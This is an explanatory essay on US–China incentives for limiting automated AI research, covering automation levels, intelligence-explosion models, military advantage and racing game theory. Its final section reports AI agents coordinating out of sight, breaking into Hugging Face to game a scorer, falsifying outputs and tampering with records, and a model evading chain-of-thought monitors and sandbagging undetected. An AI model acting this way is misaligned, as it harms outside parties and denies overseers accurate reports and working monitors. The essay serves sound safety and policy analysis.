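# First-mover incentives and international limits on automated AI research

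## What would be limited, and why states might refuse or agree

In automated AI research, AI systems design, train and test other AI systems with little or no human labour. People did nearly all of this work until a few years ago, but by late 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of it inside the leading American companies. Some of those companies' employees, along with academics and policy institutes, were urging governments to prepare a limit. This could be a ban, a cap on pace, or a rule that a person must approve certain steps. A limit would work only if the United States and China agreed to it. They are the two leading AI powers, and they treat AI as a main field of their rivalry.

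### From tool to researcher

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's staff use AI. It follows a scheme by the research group Epoch AI that divides model development into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing the idea, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. An AI tool helps a person within one phase, as when a researcher asks for a piece of code, reads it and decides what comes next. Under automation, people hand over whole phases, and then the transitions between them.

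Epoch AI also grades the levels of automation in between, on a scale that the journalist Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. At AL0 ("automation level" zero), AI plays no part. At AL3 it does large chunks of the work under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AL5 is full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the system would find a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with nobody involved. A treaty would have to set its limit somewhere on this scale, but automation increases gradually, with no obvious cutoff.

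States might want a limit because high levels of automation could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improving AI produces years of advances in months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as a loop. Better AI systems add to the effective research workforce, since a company can run many copies of them at once, and the larger workforce then produces better systems. Software matters more than hardware here, at least in the near term, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips require years of design and factory building.

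Nobody knows whether the loop would keep accelerating or slow to a halt. Chan and colleagues list four sources of friction: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs take months regardless of their designers' skill. They consider the evidence preliminary and mixed but compatible with an explosion, and think productivity gains so far are too small to start one. The paper's 22 authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, who have direct knowledge of the work and a commercial interest in how it is perceived.

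### The prize and the danger

A government would weigh its first-mover advantage, which is what it gains by reaching a capability before its rival rather than after it. This advantage can be small. If the rival gets the same system four months later and nothing irreversible has happened in between, the first state has gained only four months' use of it. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that the prospect alone might tempt rivals into pre-emptive action. They also give reasons to doubt that a lead would become decisive. Capabilities spread to other countries, some favour the defender, and even a superhuman system would have to wait for physical experiments and supply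 chains.

Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot reverse. The closest precedent came in July 2026, when OpenAI set about 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out long chains of steps on their own) to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. People regained control, so the incident does not meet the full definition, but it does show AI systems acting outside human direction at a well-funded laboratory.

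### How far automation has gone

Most of the figures come from the companies, which define them differently. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Lead" means AL4 on Epoch AI's scale. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic derived these shares from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), the company concedes that no standard method exists and that having AI systems evaluate AI-produced work carries a risk.

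OpenAI's headline claim, announced on 6 September, is that it has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim describes what a system can do, unlike Anthropic's figure, which is about who did the work. OpenAI also says its research staff now use 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The ratio counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full day to it. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced, and people still set the priorities. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

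In one outside check, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, with AI's own research probably behind most of the gain. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

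Anthropic redacted much of the evidence before publication. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. A treaty would face the same difficulty, because inspectors would want to know exactly what is driving the speed-up, and so would rival governments. The figures above also all describe American companies, and a limit between states would need comparable figures from Chinese laboratories.

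### Forms a limit could take

Governments already restrict the release of finished models. In 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). A limit on automated AI research would also have to cover models used inside the laboratory, because laboratories use their newest systems for their own research before releasing them to customers.

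The oldest of the four proposals below is to require human approval before AI systems improve themselves. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, included this requirement as a red line in a 2024 statement produced in Beijing. The statement bound no government, but it is historically significant because Chinese and Western scientists endorsed a limit on self-improvement before the practice had become routine.

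The idea of capping the pace of automated AI research gained public attention in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center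 for American Progress, a Washington think tank. The report also notes that the signatories left the pacing mechanisms undefined.

Others want a full halt. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and drew over 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since drafted a treaty with the same aim. Both proposals target superintelligence itself, and a halt to automated AI research would block what may be the fastest way to develop it. Graded response levels, like those Liu Chong has proposed in China, would instead tie agreed measures to warning signs, so that restrictions tighten as the danger grows.

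| Form of limit | What it would require | What a state would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval (Beijing statement, 2024) | A person approves before an AI system improves itself or builds a successor | Little speed today; much more once AI systems work faster than people can review |
| Cap on pace ("Pacing the Frontier", 2026) | Capabilities rise by no more than an agreed amount in a given period | The chance to pull away from a rival, or to leap past one |
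| Full halt (superintelligence letter, 2025) | Work stops until agreed conditions hold | The prize itself, the benefits for as long as the halt lasts, and in time the leading state's lead |
| Graded response levels (Liu Chong) | Stricter measures apply as indicators pass agreed thresholds | Secrecy about the indicators now; freedom of action later, perhaps at the moment when it is worth most |

How much human approval slows research depends on what a person has to approve. Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made in August 2026. Automated monitors did nearly all of the checking, flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which some 50 reached a person. Requiring a person to approve every step would therefore end the automation, but requiring approval of each new model before it joins the research is workable and, at present, would cause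 little delay. If research ever ran at ten times today's speed, a five-week review would hold up about as much progress as is now made in a year, and the temptation to approve models without careful review would grow accordingly.

A cap on the rate of AI progress and a halt at a fixed level of capability would affect leading and trailing states differently. Suppose one state is eight months ahead. Under a cap that binds both sides equally, that state keeps its eight-month lead but can't widen it. Under a halt, the trailing state can keep working until it reaches the fixed level, and the lead disappears. Leading states should therefore prefer the cap, and trailing states the halt, even if both are equally afraid of an intelligence explosion. A halt that froze every laboratory at its current level would reverse these preferences, which is one reason the word "pause" is too vague to show which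 states would benefit.

Developers could also respond to any of these limits by moving computing power to work it does not cover. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and in the following week the computing power it gave to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2 per cent. Its allocation to other models rose enough to make up about 85 per cent of that fall, as staff found other uses for the chips. States that limited one class of model but not the computing power behind it might see a similar shift.

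Every version also has a drawback unrelated to rivalry, because faster AI research could bring medical cures and other benefits years sooner. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on defences against dangerous systems. If that is right, a crude limit would slow this safety work along with the research that creates the danger. OpenAI does not treat this as a reason to proceed regardless, and says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

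### The hardest limit, or the easiest

One argument is that no limit would be harder to agree on than one on automated AI research. Most arms agreements restrict a particular weapon, and each side can form some idea of what it gives up. Automated AI research might produce the next advantage in cyber operations, weapons design and industry, so a state that cheated successfully could beat its rivals in all of them. Anthropic favours having the option of a coordinated slowdown, but it conceded in a June 2026 report that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, is more pessimistic. He thinks China is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American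 lead.

The opposite argument is that a runaway AI system would threaten every government, so each has a selfish reason to prevent one. The Center for American Progress argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to keep power, and that a rogue system that caused nationwide chaos would endanger its rule. The party probably fears an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from investors more than it fears its own companies. On this view, the United States and China could begin talking without trust or goodwill, as long as both recognize that a state gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control.

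Both arguments are compatible with a real danger and a large prize. They differ on what a government would do if it were certain that its rival was holding back. If it would race anyway, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint. If it would hold back too, the situation is a trust game, and the obstacle is doubt about the other side. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this describes a trust game, because he gives China's conduct as the reason. But a government that had no intention of stopping and wanted someone else to blame would say the same thing. A government's incentive to cheat depends heavily on how large it thinks the prize is. If it expects a lead of a few months to stay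 that size, it risks a great deal for little gain by cheating. If it expects the lead to grow until no rival can counter it, it has a motive to cheat that promises alone will not remove.

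## How a lead could grow, and whether it would be decisive

Automated AI research could multiply how much the leading state achieves in six months, so a six-month lead could become far more important without getting longer. Even so, better software would be decisive only if it let one state overpower another that has nuclear weapons, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would.

### How AI research could speed itself up

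An AI company's research workforce could grow enormously once AI systems matched expert researchers. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers today. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers on the chips available to it now. They start from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, such as parts of words) that OpenAI can generate a day. On a benchmark of research tasks, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one person's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's.

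This workforce would then improve the software it runs on. If an improvement halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the company can run twice as many on the same chips. Other improvements make each AI researcher more capable.

Whether each round of this loop comes faster than the last depends on two opposing effects. A bigger workforce makes more discoveries, but discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Economists express this with an equation in which A stands for the quality of the software and E for the amount of research labour:

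rate of improvement in A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ (lambda) measures how much progress rises when labour does, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software means more or better AI researchers. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, r. As A grows, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

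Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three areas of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages across the three areas are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. At the recent rate, the first doubling would take 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, the software would be roughly 500 times better and progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

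If the pattern continued, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 19 months, which is impossible, so the equation must stop working before then. The estimates of r are also uncertain. In two of the three research areas, Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent interval for r extends below 1 (down to 0.7 in one and 0.4 in the other), where progress from automated research would slow down. Their data come from years in which companies were rapidly adding chips, and some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from the chips, in which case r is lower than estimated. But most estimates leave out the improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, and counting those would raise r.

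The equation also leaves out computing power and data, and a shortage of either could hold research back even if r is high. If experiments have to grow as the largest training runs do, the limited evidence suggests that software advances alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not solve this by themselves, since they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for large training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and a huge automated workforce might get better at it. Chan and colleagues consider the question open.

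A shortage of data may hold back AI research less than other fields. The supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got round this by letting models make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, which works because a computer can check the answers. This can work in AI research too, since a system can change a training method and quickly see whether the result is better. In biology, feedback is slower, less reliable and more expensive. An AI system could therefore become extremely good at improving AI while remaining much worse at designing things that have to work in the physical world, which would limit the military power it brought.

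Evidence is thinnest on tasks that resist automation and could become bottlenecks. A 2026 mathematical model by Davidson and colleagues implies that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle overcome these bottlenecks. Nobody knows which tasks will be hard to automate, or how much they would delay everything else.

The remaining friction is time, since a large training run can take three months or more. Ord (2026), of Oxford University, builds a theory around this kind of delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to complete the loop once. He illustrates its importance with a model that Solomonoff proposed in 1985, in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes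 one year and the third takes six months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years.

Ord proves that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If it never falls below some minimum, even a single day, progress can't become infinite by any date, however much each generation improves on the last. He thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. An intelligence explosion would then be faster than exponential growth, but it would stay finite, and the speed-up would probably end once the loop could get no shorter. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the quantity 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as the ratio λ/β.)

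A trailing state could fall further behind in capability even if its lag in time stayed the same. In one of Ord's examples, each generation adds the square of its current level to itself, so a capability of 1 grows to 2, then 6, then 42, then 1,806. If every generation takes three months, a state that is six months behind is two generations behind. The leading state's capability is first 6 times the trailing state's, then 21 times, then 301 times. Ord warns that the loop would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

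*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, offers a test for whether "self-sustaining acceleration" has begun. The paper defines this as the point where AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in human staff, training chips or other outside inputs. AI companies are still adding chips, so a faster pace would not by itself show that progress has reached this point. Full automation would not guarantee it either, because fully automated research would slow down if r were below 1.

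Chan and colleagues cite that paper to support their view that automation has not yet set off an intelligence explosion, but add that the productivity gains from newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold. Two of the nine economists are less definite in a July note for METR (2026). They call their numerical estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They list several reasons why one might not last, including shortages of data and computing power, but find none of them overwhelming. They know least about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. AI companies have unreleased data that would help answer this. A foreign government is even worse placed to judge, and has to guess how close its rival is.

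### What happens to a six-month lag

If one state trails another by a fixed length of time, faster progress widens the gap in capability between them. Suppose that software improves threefold every year and that the trailing state is six months behind. The leading state's software is then about 1.7 times better (the square root of 3). Now suppose that both states automate their research and progress ten times as fast. Six months then bring as much progress as five years did before, so the leading state's software is 243 times better (3 to the 5th power), although the trailing state is still six months behind.

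| Assumed situation, with a six-month lag | How much better the leading state's software is |
|---|---|
| Both states progress at today's pace | 1.7 times |
| Both progress at ten times today's pace | 243 times |
| Three months after the leading state reaches a ceiling | 16 times |
| Six months after the leading state reaches the ceiling | No better |

The last two rows show what happens if progress runs into a limit. Software can't improve forever on a fixed stock of chips, and Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as physical limits approach. When the leading state stalls, the trailing state keeps improving and closes the gap within six months. We don't know how high the limit is. Progress may stall before the gap becomes large if the limit is low, but if it is high, the leading state has a long time to use its advantage, perhaps to do something that its rival can't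 undo later.

The figure of 243 depends heavily on the assumed pace of software progress. If software efficiency instead doubles every 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, a six-month lag means a 2.5-fold gap at today's pace and a gap of about 10,000-fold at ten times that pace. These figures measure only software. With a 243-fold lead, a state could do with one chip what its rival needs 243 chips to do, but it would not have 243 times as many submarines or soldiers and might not win a battle.

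### What could shorten the lag

In the table, the trailing state follows the same path six months later, but it may be able to take shortcuts, such as using open models, whose files anyone can download. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones, a figure that Chan and colleagues cite as a reason to expect capabilities to spread. The estimate compares types of model rather than countries, but it is a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China because Chinese laboratories release many of the strongest open models. It doesn't account for anything that either country's laboratories have kept private.

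At today's pace of progress, a four-month lag is small and, on the assumptions above, makes the best closed model 1.4 times better than the best open one. If progress were ten times faster, the same lag would make it 39 times better. Open models would then preserve the balance between states only if they followed the best closed models much more closely than they do now.

A laboratory can also copy a rival's model by training its own on large numbers of the rival model's answers, a method developers call distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that this helps followers catch up, while diminishing returns make it harder for the leader to pull away. Ideas also spread through published research and people who change jobs. But these routes depend on the leading state's openness. If a laboratory kept its best system for its own research, outsiders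 could not distil it, and a government that believed it was in a race would have good reason to stop its scientists from publishing.

Even a developer that shares nothing could lose its lead overnight if a spy stole its model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest can withstand a determined operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and doubt that a quick effort of a few months could raise them to level 4 or 5.

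A state that stole a model would still need people able to run and improve it, although AI systems might supply some of that expertise. It would also have to move fast. If it took two months to steal a model and put it to work while its rival progressed at ten times today's pace, the stolen model would by then be about six times worse than the rival's newest one. A single theft would help only briefly, so the trailing state would have to keep stealing and risk discovery each time.

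In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage writes that American companies and their partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands make most of the world's advanced AI chips. If a shortage of chips slows the leading state's research, its rival has more time to catch up. But a trailing state with a tenth as many chips could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers, so it would fall behind again even if it had stolen exactly the same software. Export controls on chips might therefore do more than secrecy to preserve an American lead, and China would have good reason to ask about chips before agreeing to any limit on research.

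### Whether better AI could defeat a nuclear power

Many supporters of racing expect AI to bring overwhelming military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024: "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who quote him, reconstruct the reasoning. Large numbers of AI systems would take over most kinds of work, which would speed up the economy and science. The richer and more advanced state would then build better weapons. This is roughly how industrial strength turned into military strength in the past.

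Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to repeating it. Submarines and mobile missile launchers are hard to find, so a country that has them can expect to strike back even after a surprise attack. To gain a decisive advantage, a rival would need a way to prevent that retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear AI could locate and destroy the submarines and launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence possible. AI could also help an attacker break into the systems that carry launch orders and block the order to retaliate.

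The political scientist James Fearon thinks none of this is likely to work. His chapter in the Perry World House volume, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", is meant to cover everything from current AI to superintelligence. An attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If 1,000 separate steps each had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the chance of all of them working would be only 37 per cent. This calculation is too simple because a real attack would include back-ups, but the attacker could not reliably find out the true odds. The defender could also cheaply reduce the attacker's chances by adding decoys.

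Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. A state that feared such a defence could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory or hide them on the seabed. Fearon expects that any damage cyberattacks did to command systems would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered.

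Economic growth would not help much either. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Even with a far larger arsenal, the United States has not been able to make North Korea stop building more weapons. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Now it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state fighting for its survival can bid very high.

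One objection is that Fearon considers only methods people can think of. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing how a superintelligent system might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon's reply to this kind of argument is that if AI could do anything physics allows, there would be no point in comparing policies, and racing would make no sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. This is a fair point against racing, but it does not show that the powers are impossible. Fearon also concedes that highly effective mind control, if one side got it first, would undo his argument.

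Timing also supports Fearon's conclusion. If the software gap is large for only six months or a year, the leading state has to turn its better software into working sensors, interceptors or drones within that time. That takes factories, production lines and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other. The trailing state also needs time to build decoys and new launchers, but it can start as soon as it sees the danger, and it already has its warheads. Cyber operations are the exception, since they need little new hardware. A leading state might use them to slow its rival's research rather than to disarm the rival, which would prolong the software gap and leave more time to build the hardware. That seems the most plausible route from a temporary lead to a decisive one.

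Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the lead would grow large enough to be decisive. They argue that there may be no finishing line of the kind supporters of racing tend to imagine, beyond which the winner dominates anyone with a weaker system. A state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite research by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which gives little reason to expect that a lead in AI would quickly bring military dominance, and they note that robotics is advancing comparatively slowly. An intelligence explosion is the obvious way for a gap of one level to become a gap of fifteen, but they answer that a state must remain in control of its AI to have any advantage at all, and that an explosion would make this harder.

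The evidence therefore suggests that a lead wouldn't be decisive against a nuclear power, though it doesn't rule this out. Smaller advantages remain likely. Fearon's argument is mostly about invasion and threats to a state's vital interests, and he expects AI to matter a great deal for economies and armed forces. A state that was years ahead in cyber operations could steal secrets, disrupt its rival's industry and prevail in many lesser disputes without testing the rival's nuclear deterrent. Countries without nuclear weapons would be much more vulnerable to such a state. A government might break an agreement for gains like these.

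### Why a false belief is enough to start a race

Governments act on what they believe they would gain by winning the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how much depends on this belief by scoring the four possible outcomes for a state, with higher scores being better. They start with the scores a supporter of racing might give, then change two of them. Only the order of the scores matters.

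| Outcome for one state | As a supporter of racing sees it | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting that a win would be decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns of scores are both a prisoner's dilemma. The danger reduces the score for a joint race from 2 to 1, but that is still better than the 0 a state gets for holding back while its rival races, so the danger alone does not change what each side should do. In the last column, a state scores 3 whether or not it races, as long as its rival holds back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

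This is true only in a narrow sense. On the same scores, a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is sometimes better and never worse. A government with even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. When the rival holds back, restraint is better only if racing alone scores less than 3, which means that doing so must have serious dangers or drawbacks of its own.

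Suppose, though, that one government believes a lead would never be decisive and scores racing alone at only 2, while its rival still believes a lead would be decisive and scores it at 4. The rival will race whatever the first government does. The first government knows this, so it must choose between 1 for racing and 0 for holding back, and it races too. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3, because one of them was wrong about whether a lead would be decisive. The same reasoning applies if the first government only suspects that its rival holds this belief, even if the rival doesn't, and its own decision to race will look to the rival like proof that a lead would be decisive.

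Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this the danger of a self-fulfilling prophecy. In their view, no race to build human-level AI was under way in 2025, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and skilled people still moved between countries. They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless, but argue that such certainty is unrealistic because a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. This argument is reasonable as long as the rival can see the restraint and believes it will last.

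Such a mistaken belief would be hard to correct. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, can't easily be counted, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead and by how much. Fearon's point about rehearsal adds to the difficulty, because if nobody can test a disarming strike, neither the leading state nor the trailing one can be sure whether it would work. Each government's advisers may also have reasons to exaggerate, since a company that wants fewer rules or more public money benefits if officials think the winner takes everything.

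States have reacted to feared advantages before. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defences appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. The United States had no shield capable of stopping a full Russian missile attack, but Russia was preparing for defences it might face later, and the United States now has another weapon to worry about. A state that expected AI to make its submarines detectable might react similarly by adding warheads or hiding bombs abroad. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

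Disbelief in superintelligence may have weakened the incentive to race so far. Rendall and colleagues think that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it, and that China does not yet appear set on racing to build it. A government that does not take superintelligence seriously has little reason either to race for it or to negotiate a limit. Clear signs that a rival's AI research had started to accelerate by itself could change its mind about both within weeks.

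## Why losing control would harm both sides, and why that may not unite them

A government that believed in an intelligence explosion would fear that its rival might trigger one first. It would also have reason to fear that nobody could control the result. The burdens of an arms race usually fall on one side or the other. A state that builds missiles pays for them, its rival becomes less safe, and an accident at a missile factory kills people nearby. But loss of control over a very capable AI system could harm every country, including those that opposed building it.

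Rendall and colleagues explain why the harm might spread. The system could harm people without being hostile, for example by using up resources they need while pursuing some other goal. Almost any goal would also give it a reason to seek power and stop people from switching it off, and it could copy itself across the internet to countries that had no part in building it.

In most arms races a state is pleased when its rival's weapon fails, but no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. Rendall and colleagues conclude that each state has a reason to share methods of preventing such a loss of control. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

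A smaller failure would harm the two sides less evenly. If an AI system disrupted one country's power grid before engineers shut the system down, the rival might be unharmed or even benefit. The agents that escaped OpenAI's control in July 2026 broke into an AI company, which gave Beijing no obvious reason to feel attacked. The two sides therefore have the strongest common interest in preventing a larger failure, of a kind that has never happened.

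### Fewer people checking the work

Automating research raises the risk of losing control, partly because it removes people from the work. Chan and colleagues warn that people will then have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. AI systems can do some of the checking, as they already do at Anthropic. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports one researcher's view that agents generate too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. But nobody yet knows how to make AI oversight of AI reliable.

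A flawed system could also damage its successors. Suppose a model is slightly too willing to break rules to get a task done. If it writes training data for the next model or grades that model's answers, it may pass on the same tendency, and the next model will then help train the one after. Chan and colleagues fear that misaligned systems could "poison" their successors this way. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Nobody has shown that these supervisors passed on a flaw, but OpenAI now relies on an arrangement that would make it possible.

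Such flaws are hard to find because developers train models largely by rewarding behaviour, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Rendall and colleagues note that the difference may appear only once a model is in use, and that the best models can often detect when someone is testing them. Faster progress would leave less time to find these flaws.

### What the 2026 incidents show

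The July incident is the best-documented case of AI agents acting together outside human direction. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI for an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how an automatic scorer graded their tests so they could trick it.

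Agents deliberately falsified outputs in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators studied. All the examples they saw were trials that a reader would easily notice, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Nothing here suggests a plan to seize power, but it is worrying that an ordinary aim, getting a good score, was enough to make hundreds of agents attack an outside company. Their coordination also matters for oversight, because a laboratory that uses AI systems to check each other needs them not to join in each other's cheating.

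The inquiry covered only seven days in July and did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The second question matters most for judging the risk of catastrophe. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators gives a personal opinion that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

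Developers catch such behaviour early mainly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it acts, but this method is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's technical documentation calls the change a "substantial decrease".

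In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. It is also the first released model to reach OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures, which OpenAI calls imperfect: how well a model can reason without writing its reasoning down, and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models and some design changes improve the first. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and data generated by other models can increase the second. Automated research would probably use a great deal of both reinforcement learning and model-generated data, so the methods that speed it up may also make it harder to supervise.

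In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It was evasive mostly in tests where OpenAI had told it to be, and the company found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text. But a model that reveals less of its thinking also gives monitors less to flag, so part of the improvement could be only apparent. Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests, which makes good test results harder to trust.

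This evidence counts against the belief that a well-funded developer would notice trouble in time. A government relies on that belief if it thinks its own laboratories are safe enough to race. The evidence does not show that an AI system could escape for good. A catastrophe would require systems that kept running outside their developer's computers and defeated every attempt to remove them, and in July people regained control.

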